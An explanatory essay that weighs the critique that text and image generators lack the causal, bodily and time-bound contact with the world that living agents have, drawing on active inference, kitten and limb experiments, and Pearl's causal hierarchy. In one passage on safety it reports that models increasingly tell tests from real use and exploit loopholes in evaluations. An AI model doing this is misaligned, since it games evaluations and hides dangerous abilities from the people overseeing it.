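# Text and image generators compared with living agents: causal experience, time and practical checks

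## The critique and the machines it describes

Text and image generators are programs that learn the patterns in a large collection of writing or pictures and produce new material of the same kind. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was a text generator; Midjourney and DALL-E 3 are image generators. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that these programs lack the contact with the world that living agents have, which are organisms that act to keep themselves alive. A generator works from what people wrote, drew or photographed, whereas a child or a cat learns what happens when it acts, has a body with its own rhythms (heartbeat, sleep, hunger), and can get hurt. The critics conclude, some more firmly than others, that people should trust a generator's judgement less than its fluency suggests.

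### The argument in six claims

Laid out as premises and conclusions, the critique runs as follows.

1. Generators learn from records without acting.
2. So they lack the causal knowledge that living agents gain by acting.
3. They stand outside the time rhythms of living bodies.
4. Nothing corrects them, and they have nothing at stake.
5. Judgement without causal knowledge, bodily rhythm, correction or a stake is undisciplined.
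6. So relying on generators is unsafe in a way that more data will not mend.

In claim 4, "correction" means information from the world that a judgement was wrong, and a "stake" is something the judging agent itself can gain or lose. Either can serve as a pragmatic check, which is anything in practice that disciplines judgement.

No single text contains the whole argument, which draws on several authors, some of whom would reject its last steps. The philosopher Andy Clark gives the most compact version of the early claims in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). Clark argues that brains and generators both learn to predict incoming data, but much of what a brain has to predict is how its own actions will change what it senses next. He often sees his cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail does cause the wailing and scratching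 that follow, and a creature that acts needs to distinguish these two kinds of link. A text generator gets only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of such episodes and cannot run new experiments of its own.

That covers claims 1 and 2. Clark also touches on both halves of claim 4. He says the generator has no way to test its own model of the world, whereas some of a brain's predictions, such as those about thirst and hunger, keep the organism alive. But he stops well short of claim 6. He grants that text offers "a real window onto our world" and says that none of the missing ingredients is obviously out of reach for future AI.

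Some AI researchers also make Claim 1. Physics World reported a talk in Heidelberg in which the machine-learning researcher David Silver contrasted an "era of human data", when AI takes in information passively, with an "era of experience", when it learns by exploring, as a baby does. Claim 3 comes mainly from philosophers of life and process, and from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who appeals to time in an argument about consciousness. Claims 5 and 6 are the hardest to find stated in full in print.

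The steps also differ in strength. Claim 2 follows from claim 1 only if records cannot teach causes, and *Glamour muscles* (2023), a paper on what it means to have a body, denies this. It argues that a program without a body needs only a large enough dataset of relevant observations to infer cause and effect. Acting to choose one's own inputs would then make learning faster but not different in kind. If so, the second half of claim 6 fails too, because more data would fix the fault. Claim 3 does not depend on claim 1, since a robot could act all day and still have no heartbeat. Claim 6 follows from claim 5 only if the discipline has to be inside the system, a premise critics seldom state. Bridge calculations have nothing at stake, but engineers rely on them because engineers check them and are accountable for them.

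### Forerunners, and Segall's version

Versions of the critique predate generators. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on a body and on familiarity with situations, which no programmer can write down as rules. From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion in engineering and built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, without consulting a stored description of the world. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development* describes such robots as parallel units, each linked to the world through sensing and acting, and held together by a shared body. Dreyfus was criticizing software made of explicit rules, which modern generators are not. His objection to rules therefore does not carry over to them unchanged, though his point about the body does.

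Matthew Segall (2025) combines several of these claims in *The Philosophical Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Segall works in the tradition of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that reality consists of processes and experiences rather than inert matter. The chapter begins with embodiment, which means having a body that one depends on and uses to sense and act. Living things constantly make and repair themselves, and they cease to exist if they stop. Segall thinks conscious agency grows out of this precariousness. AI systems do not make themselves, so he infers that they lack any sense of which data matter and which they can ignore. He cites Jaeger and colleagues, who argue that no algorithm can fully reproduce the way organisms pick out what is relevant.

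Segall's next theme is evolution. He says that a lineage of organisms, by adapting to one environment after another for billions of years, has acquired a deep memory of how to stay in time with the planet's rhythms. His example is a migrating bird, whose route depends on inherited ways of aligning itself with magnetic fields, weather and ecological cues. A neural network trains for a short period and has no such ancestry, so Segall expects even sophisticated AI to miss subtle features of the Earth and make "rather obvious mistakes". His three themes are connected, because the fragile body makes some things matter, evolution has stored what mattered, and much of what it stored is timing. Segall repeats this view in *Part V* of a 2026 book, where he writes that life "internalizes cosmic and terrestrial rhythms".

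The argument has a weakness. Segall expects obvious mistakes because the machines have not met certain situations before, but more or better data could in principle make up for that lack of experience, especially since the records come from creatures who do have the ancestry. The point about self-making is different, because no amount of text will turn a program into something that has to keep itself alive. Only this second point could support claim 6, and the chapter does not use it that way. When Segall warns there that more computing power will not solve everything, he is writing about inequality, work and other social problems, not the systems' reliability.

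He comes closer to claims 2, 5 and 6 in *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence*, an edited 2025 conversation with the podcaster Kent Bye. He says that machine learning finds correlations in huge datasets and that people slide into treating them as causes. This is primarily a mistake by the people who read the output. He also urges caution before anyone lets such systems make important decisions or judgement calls, because he says they cannot take the whole context into account.

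### How a text generator learns

Whether claim 1 is true depends on how developers build these systems, which they do in stages. The first and largest stage is pre-training. The developer collects a vast amount of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes a stretch of this text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text.

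Suppose the text begins "The cat scratched the person who trod on its", and suppose the network gives "tail" a probability of 0.5 and "paw" a probability of 0.02. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

If the record continues with "tail", the loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If it continues with "paw", the loss is −ln 0.02, about 3.91. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. After the adjustment, "tail" might get a probability of 0.52, and the loss on this example would fall to about 0.65. The procedure repeats this for an enormous number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the average of these losses over a test text is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.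 Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, uses base-2 logarithms, which give a loss of 1 bit for "tail" and about 5.6 bits for "paw". A compression program using the network's forecasts would need at least that many bits to store each word, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

In this procedure, the network learns passively, meaning from data that its own actions did not produce, exactly as claim 1 describes. Training corrects the network at every token, but by checking its predictions against the recorded text, not against the world. Where the text contains a falsehood, the network lowers its loss by predicting the falsehood.

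Predicting the next token has produced more than such a simple exercise might suggest. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 show log-perplexity on its main test set falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical (geometric average) probability of the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. The test text was computer code that the models had not seen in training, so the figures do not directly measure knowledge of cats.

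### How an image generator learns

Most image generators learn by removing noise, a method called diffusion. A program adds random values to the pixels of a captioned picture. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the added noise. In a simplified example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the program adds 0.30, so the network receives 0.90. If the network estimates the noise at 0.20, its error is 0.10, and the loss for that pixel is the error squared, 0.01. As with text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with millions of pictures, at noise levels from slight grain to pure static.

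To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise and the user's caption. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the two steps repeat until an image is left. Some newer systems instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a text generator predicts words. In both designs, the network learns from pictures that people chose to take or draw, and it never moves around an object to see the back.

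### Learning from results, and acting through tools

After pre-training, developers of text generators usually have the network imitate good sample answers, which is still learning from records. In reinforcement learning, the network instead learns from its own attempts at a task. Something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, from a second network that imitates those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

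In a common training scheme, the network might write four programs for the same problem. One passes and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the average is 0.25. The training procedure raises the probability of every token in the successful program in proportion to how far its reward is above the average, 0.75, and lowers the probability of the tokens in each failed program in proportion to how far its reward is below the average, 0.25. The network had no record of which attempt would work and learned from the results of its own actions. This is active learning, though the environment here was a set of software tests.

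Tools let a generator act while it is being used. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the generator's commands on a computer or a website and feeds the results back as new text. A generator that works in steps like this is an AI agent. If its code crashes, it receives the error message and generates a different command. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, so the lesson is lost after the task unless the harness saves notes or the developer later trains on the episode. According to Raschka, pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

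### How well claim 1 fits the systems of 2026

Claim 1 describes pre-training better than it describes the finished systems of 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reports that reasoning models now operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Image generators fit the claim more closely, since most of them produce a picture and stop.

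It is too early, however, to drop the claim for text generators, as there is some disagreement about how much the later stages contribute. Pachocki (2026), who builds these systems, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is close to claim 1. Critics of "passive" training have also moved towards a middle position. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) allow that an interactive stage, typically much shorter, can follow pre-training.

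The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to training after pre-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, and less to larger models alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. Other things changed in the same few months, so the timing alone does not identify the cause. One measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that kind of setting. If this explanation is right, practice helps most on tasks similar to those practised, which is roughly what a supporter of claim 1 would predict.

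To fit current systems, claim 1 would therefore have to be weakened to say that a text generator gets most of its knowledge from records and then learns from the results of its own actions, for a shorter time and mostly in settings that developers have built. "Nothing corrects them" in claim 4 also needs to be weakened, since a failed software test fully counts as a correction. The second half of claim 4, about stakes, still holds because adding tools does not give a system anything to lose.

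### Competence, consciousness and safety

Writers who defend the critique often treat three separate questions as one. The first is competence, or what a system can do, which tests can largely settle. The second is consciousness, or whether the system has any experience, for which there is no agreed test. The third is safety, or whether people come to harm when they use the system or depend on it. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a newborn baby is probably conscious but can do very little, while a pocket calculator is good at sums and nobody supposes that it feels anything.

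Segall's conversation with Bye shows how easily questions of competence, safety and understanding merge. He says his robot vacuum cleaner twice ran over dog mess that its sensors should have detected, while a cat easily steps around its own litter. This is a point about competence. He then warns against letting machine-learning systems make judgement calls, which is about safety, and remarks that they have no understanding. Later he says that language models will always make silly mistakes because they understand nothing they say. But the vacuum cleaner is an odd example for the critique, because it has a body, senses, moves and gets results from its own movements, and it still failed. The anecdote is evidence against machines that lack a cat's abilities, whatever their training, and not against learning from text in particular.

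Even if generators lack experience, we can't infer from that which tasks they will fail. In the same conversation, Segall traces arithmetic back to an intuition of rhythm and felt time. He may be right about how people came to count, but a model that in his view has no such intuition has now produced new mathematics. Either the ability does not need the intuition, or the records pass on enough of what the intuition gave to people. Clark is more careful. He sets aside "true conscious awareness" as intractable for now and argues only about action and knowledge. Seth takes up the question Clark sets aside, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism. Someone could accept Seth's whole argument and still think that a generator gives excellent advice on practical matters such as drains.

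The confusion matters most for safety, because greater competence can make a system either safer or more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failures the critics would expect, such as invented information, flawed code and misleading advice. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which could cause evaluators to miss dangerous abilities. This second problem gets worse as systems get better at recognizing their situation.

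Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, goes further and argues that the nearer threat is a digital system with strong agency of the biological kind, whether or not it is highly intelligent. Organisms use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue only goals that people assign to them. In Hossaini's view, their lack of a drive to stay alive, which claim 4 counts as a defect, is one reason they are less dangerous.

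## How acting on the world differs from watching it

The fullest scientific case for separating generators from living agents comes from researchers who treat the brain as a prediction system. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) develops a contrast between brains and generators drawn by Clark, one of its five authors. The argument rests on the theory of another author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Both brains and generators use a generative model, which predicts the data it receives, but an organism's model also has to help control its body and keep it alive. Each action tests the model's predictions about that action's effects. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that models which learn passively lack it.

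A follow-up, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), complicates the contrast between acting and watching. Looking is itself a way of acting, because an eye movement or some other action comes before almost every sensation. Animals also influence what they learn by choosing where to go, and even a child who sits and watches a teacher does so in a social setting and for a purpose. A generator in pre-training has no such choice, because its predictions don't affect which text it receives next.

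### Active inference

The theory behind both papers is active inference. It begins with hidden causes, which are states of the world that reach the brain only through their effects on the senses. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, write the generative model as

P(o,s) = P(o|s) P(s)

In principle, the brain could use Bayes' theorem to work out P(s|o), the probability of each hidden cause s, such as the position of a cup, given an observation o, such as a touch on the fingers. The theorem uses P(s), the probability of the cause before the observation, and P(o|s), the probability of the observation if that cause is present. But it also requires P(o), the total probability of the observation across every possible cause, and there are usually far too many causes to add up.

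The theory therefore has the brain keep an approximate belief, Q(s), and improve it by lowering a quantity called variational free energy:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s)]

E means the average over the possible causes, weighted by Q(s). The same quantity splits into two parts:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The average measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact answer, and it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln P(o), is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. A text generator's loss has the same form.

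An organism can lower its free energy (F) by changing its belief, which is perception, or by acting to change what it senses. During pre-training, a network can only do the equivalent of perception, because it can adjust its weights to fit the text but cannot change the text.

To choose between possible actions, the organism has to score results that it has not yet observed. The usual score is the expected free energy, G, of a plan π:

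G(π) = −E[ln P(o|C)] − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)]

E averages over the causes and observations expected under the plan. C stands for the organism's preferences, and P(o|C) is high for observations it prefers or needs, so the first term measures how far the expected observations fall short of those preferences. Q(s|π) is the organism's belief before it sees the result of the plan, and Q(s|o,π) is its belief afterwards, so the second average is the information it expects to gain. The best plan has the lowest G. According to The Montreal Review's *the infinity of the brain and the void of the machine*, this is why Friston can describe all behaviour as minimizing surprise, since the organism both resolves its uncertainty and avoids outcomes that would be out of character for it.

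### Reaching for a cup in the dark

Suppose someone wakes at night and wants the cup of water on the bedside table. She thinks the cup is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. When she sweeps her hand over the correct side, she finds it nine times out of ten. She sweeps the left side and feels nothing.

The model assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to "the cup is on the left and I missed it" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 to "the cup is on the right". The total probability of feeling nothing was 0.28, so the surprise is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. If she keeps her old belief, F is 1.84. If she changes it to 0.29 for the left and 0.71 for the right, F falls to 1.27. Changing her belief further cannot lower F, because it now equals the surprise of feeling nothing, and she has to move to feel something different.

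Suppose also that her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to having the cup in her hand and 0.1 to not having it. If another sweep is as reliable as the last, and the lamp would show for certain where the cup is, her options score as follows.

| Next action | Practical cost | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach to the right | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Sweep the left again | 1.74 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
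| Switch on the lamp | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Lie still | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

Reaching to the right ranks first because it will probably get her the cup. Turning on the lamp is the most informative option, but it ranks third because it does not put a cup in her hand. It ranks above lying still, which also doesn't get her the cup and teaches her nothing. A calculation that looked two steps ahead would value the lamp more, because the light would make her next reach more reliable.

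A program could compute G without a living body. An AI agent repairing software faces a similar choice between running a test, which gives information, and submitting its repair, which may finish the job. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concludes that language models fit the active inference framework, except that they lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. He also thinks this loop may close. Tools have since largely closed it for AI agents, at least while they work on a task.

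The formula is also limited as evidence. With suitable preferences, G can describe almost any behaviour, so it cannot show that passive learners fail to understand things. Supporters of the theory also disagree about what a generative model is. On one reading, its structure resembles that of the world, as a map's does. Ramstead and colleagues reject this and argue that the model is a means of controlling action. The dispute matters for generators because a system could copy a map-like model without acting in the world itself. A model that controls action depends much more on the particular body it controls, so records made by other bodies would be a poorer source for it.

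### Telling one's own effects from other events

When the scene in front of a moving animal shifts, the animal has to work out whether it moved or something else did, a problem that a pure spectator would not have. Nervous systems do this using corollary discharge, a copy of the command to the muscles that the brain also sends to the areas that process sensation. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described how this could work. The brain uses the copy to predict the sensation that the movement should cause, then compares the prediction with the sensation that arrives. The animal's own movement explains whatever matches the prediction, and any difference must have come from outside.

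When you turn your eyes, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, but the room looks still. If you press gently on the side of one eye through the lid, the room appears to jump, because your brain sent the eye muscles no command and so had no copy of one to predict the shift. The woman reaching for her cup uses the same mechanism. She expects a cold, smooth touch at the end of the reach, so a cold touch halfway there is more likely to be something else, such as the cat's nose.

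Pezzulo and colleagues point out that even primitive organisms have some form of corollary discharge, and they regard the ability to separate self from environment as a foundation for deeper understanding. This ability also helps an animal learn causes. If a sound follows a command that the animal issues at times it chooses, each repetition makes coincidence less likely. A network's pre-training text contains no such commands, because the network did not write any of it.

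AI agents have a partial substitute in the harness, which marks which parts of the running text the model produced and which came back from a tool. But these labels only identify where the text came from. If a web page looks different after the agent clicks a button, the agent still has to work out whether its click changed the page or somebody else edited it.

Philosophers distinguished contact with the world from a view of it well before active inference. In *Symbolism, Its Meaning and Effect* (1927), Whitehead described two ways of perceiving the world directly. In "presentational immediacy", a person clearly perceives colours, shapes and sounds. In "causal efficacy", the person has a vaguer sense of being acted on by the body and by what has just happened. Whitehead thought that even the simplest organisms perceive through causal efficacy in a rudimentary way, but that only relatively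 complex ones have presentational immediacy. He was arguing against David Hume, who held that we perceive one event following another but never perceive the causing. Whitehead replied with the example of a man who blinks when a light flashes in a dark room. The man says the flash made him blink, and that he knows this because he felt it.

A photograph preserves much of the display but none of the feeling of being acted on, so an image generator learns from a record of only one of Whitehead's two modes. This resembles the argument in *Generating meaning*, except that the blinking man did nothing to test his belief about the flash, and people who feel sure about a cause can be wrong. Whitehead gives a reason to think that organisms are in causal contact with their surroundings, but he does not show that this contact makes their causal judgements accurate. Acting and checking the result could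 make those judgements accurate.

### The carried kittens

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether an animal has to act in order to learn. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanical linkage moved its partner in the same way, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a glass-topped platform with a shallow drop under one side and what looks like a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

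In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether being carried had made the kittens passive or afraid in general. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking, but failed with the other. General fear can't explain why a kitten would fail with only one eye. In another experiment, they let previously carried kittens walk for a few hours a day. These kittens learned to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface, but they needed significantly more hours than kittens that had always walked.

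Held's group found similar effects in people wearing prisms that shift the visual scene sideways. People corrected for the shift if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. More surprisingly, people who moved the wheelchair themselves did not adapt either. They acted and saw the results, but the test depended on the link between vision and walking, which moving the wheelchair did not train. This agrees with the evidence that reinforcement learning helps AI systems most on tasks like those they practised.

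Other researchers had trouble reproducing Held's results. Several teams found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that movement matters only because it gives the learner certain kinds of information. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought self-produced movement helped people adapt but was not essential.

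The kitten experiment was particularly hard to repeat. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens had paid less attention. Some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race around a track. Others could make a go-cart move by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that received similar light with nothing to hold their attention did not. Walk's team concluded that attention explained the result better than walking did. However, the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads, and head movements reveal depth because near objects shift more than far ones. The experiment therefore shows that kittens can learn to perceive depth without walking, but not that they can do so without acting.

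Using the carried kitten as a model of a generator has a further problem. The kitten could move its legs, but those movements had no regular connection with where it went or what it saw, so it got misleading information about the effects of its actions, which may be worse than getting none. A text generator in pre-training doesn't get this misleading information. It also learns from the records of many people in different situations, while the kitten had a few hours a day in one carousel.

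### Understanding actions without performing them

Some theories of perception also give action a role in understanding other people. When people watch someone reach for a cup, parts of their own motor system become active, as if they were preparing to reach too. According to motor simulation theories, observers understand the movement by covertly imitating it. Studying people born without arms allows a direct test, because they have no learned motor commands for reaching with a hand. If the imitation is necessary, they should have difficulty understanding other people's hand movements.

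In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza ran eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. The participants varied somewhat, but they could recognize, predict, understand and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people. Observers tend to see a moving arm slightly further along than it is, unless that further position would be awkward for a real arm. The participants made the same error with the same exception, so they had acquired some knowledge of how arms bend without having typical arms themselves.

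Studies of single tasks support the same conclusion. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who judged whether drawings showed left or right hands as quickly and accurately as a control group. His response times also depended on how awkward each position would be for a hand. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis efficiently recognize expressions they have never made.

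Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found a limit to this ability in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 controls. In one task, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips started at a third of a second and lengthened in steps until the participants recognized the action. Those without typical arms showed no sign of a disadvantage, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7 for the controls.

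In another task, the films showed the actor only as 12 moving dots at the head and main joints. The seven participants who had legs recognized a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. On actions that depend mainly on the legs, they scored 18 and the controls 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds. Both groups recognized nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from the dots.

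In 2016, the researchers concluded that vision alone was enough even for such impoverished films, because two of their first five participants did well on them. They withdrew that conclusion after testing more people. They now suggest that vision is enough for familiar actions in good conditions, and that motor experience helps when the evidence is poor. For instance, an observer who can silently imitate an unclear movement may hold it in memory longer while working out what it is.

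Vannuscorps and Caramazza acknowledge that people born without arms may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. That would change what the results show about typical brains, but it would not help critics of generators much. If a different learning process can produce the same understanding, the usual experience isn't necessary. A stronger objection is that these participants lack only one kind of action, while a network in pre-training lacks every kind. All their lives, the participants have used their feet or mouths to handle things, moved their eyes to what interests them, and talked to people who have arms.

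The kitten and limb experiments also measured different abilities. The cliff test measures whether an animal can use vision to guide its own body, and it makes sense that this depends on having moved that body. The video tests measure whether someone can recognize what another person is doing. A robot needs the first ability, while a generator that answers questions about people mostly needs the second, and there is only weak evidence that recognizing an action requires having performed it. The results with the dots do suggest that a generator is likely to have trouble with unfamiliar cases where the record leaves out most of what a participant would have felt.

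### Whether enough data could replace action

Pezzulo and colleagues grant that agency might be unnecessary if the training data were large and varied enough. Such data might contain every relevant connection between events, so a system would arrive at an effective model of the world no matter how it had obtained the data. They give several reasons for doubting this.

A system that learns only from what people know and say may be unable to discover anything new, because it cannot experiment. AI systems have produced new mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of this kind, but these systems also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Their results therefore count against the idea that a system needs a body to go beyond what people already know, and leave open whether it could do so from human records alone.

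The authors also argue that an agent which selects its own inputs can infer causes and build a compact model of what matters for its purposes. Observation has formal limits as a source of causal knowledge. A compact model is more efficient to learn and use, but that doesn't make it necessary. The authors also worry that training away from the real world leaves a system badly prepared for noise and ambiguity, a concern that applies most directly to robots. If robots can't cope with ordinary homes and roads, they suggest, people may simplify those places to suit the robots.

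They describe three routes to embodied AI. One is to keep scaling up what already works, adding video, readings from robots' joints, human demonstrations and practice in simulators. They accept that this may be enough for many jobs. The owner of a robot that can tidy a house, for example, has little reason to care whether it learned the way a child does.

A second possibility is to have systems learn mainly through their own interaction with the world. This would give them an endless supply of new data and might lead to solutions that no human has thought of. For example, a digital sports coach could learn which advice works by seeing how athletes perform after taking it. Learning this way is much harder for robots, because motors respond late, parts wear out and every trial takes real time. With any system that learns this way, people would also have fewer opportunities to oversee what it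 learns.

The authors are most hopeful about a third approach, in which systems learn together with people, much as a football player learns to pass among teammates who are ready to receive the ball. A system that learned this way might acquire social norms along with its physical skills, and people could correct misunderstandings early. The authors say this kind of training is largely unexplored and nobody has established whether it is feasible. They also expect it might sacrifice some superhuman abilities, because the system would have to fit human expectations.

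## What recorded data can teach about cause and effect

Pezzulo and colleagues cite the formal limits of observation as an argument against learning from data alone. These limits come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. Claim 2 of the critique, that generators lack the causal knowledge living agents gain by acting, depends on how far the limits apply to a machine that learns from text.

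### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call Pearl's levels seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives everyday examples of the lower two. How likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease is a question of seeing, written P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x is present. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question of doing, written P(y|do(x)), where "do" marks an intervention: someone sets x from outside instead of observing its value. Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

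Observing and intervening can lead to opposite conclusions about cause and effect. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its doctors give a drug mostly to those who are very ill.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severely ill | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 500 mildly ill | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups. But someone who knows only who took the drug and who recovered would calculate:

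P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

The drug looks harmful because the people who took it were sicker to begin with. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, or to no one, the mix of patients would stay half and half:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

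P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

A randomized trial would give these two figures, but even a perfect trial would leave questions of imagining open. One such question is whether a mildly ill patient who got the drug in the trial and recovered would have recovered without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, 80 of every 90 such patients would have, or 89%. If it helps some people and harms others, the number could be as low as 70 of 90, or 78%. The trial can't narrow this range, because nobody both takes the drug and goes without it. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note from Pearl's university, explains that answering such questions requires equations for how each outcome comes about, or at least some knowledge of what those equations are like.

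### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every causal system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem with the exceptions having measure zero, so a system picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

The hospital's recovery rates of 58% with the drug and 72% without it would also fit a hospital where doctors assign the drug by coin toss and the drug really does cut the recovery rate by 14 points. Records that leave out severity would look the same in both hospitals, even with a million more patients. This counts against the argument in *Glamour muscles* that a program without a body needs only a large enough set of relevant observations. Such a program also needs either assumptions about where the observations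 came from or observations of experiments.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information observations can leave out. In the family of systems it studies, a rule of fixed length answers every question about what would be observed, but predicting the effects of interventions takes an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of variables. The paper offers this as one reason why training on observations does not guarantee competence at interventions. The result concerns worst cases, and many everyday systems may be easier.

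The theorem allows more to be learned from recorded data than critics of generators sometimes suppose. If the hospital's records include severity, and an analyst knows that severity influenced the treatment and not the other way round, she can weight the two groups equally and get 0.70 and 0.60 without an experiment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states more generally that observation without assumptions never settles every question about the effects of actions, and that researchers get around this by ruling out some causal models by assumption. The theorem also applies to living agents. A doctor who only watched the first hospital, and couldn't tell who was severely ill, would be misled as badly as any machine.

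### The prize and the frog

A generator that learns by predicting people's behaviour and then has to act itself faces an unusual form of confounding. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

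As a spectator, the model does well. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. If the model takes the expert's place without information about where the prize is, it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice like any other entry in the records, it repeats the calculation above and assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in box 1, even though the box holds a frog half the time. The same would happen if it picked box 2.

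The mistake is to use the expert's probabilities for a choice the expert didn't make. The model picked at random, so it was equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize was:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

P(finding the prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. They point out that the brain's corollary discharge, its copy of each command to the muscles, prevents a similar confusion.

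Feedback does not always correct this error. In a second example, the model plays a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best machine, rather than any particular rival, to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one. Together, the two changes double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In two of the three published sample runs, a model making this error spent most of its 20 turns on a wrong machine. In all three runs of the corrected version, the model settled on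 the right one.

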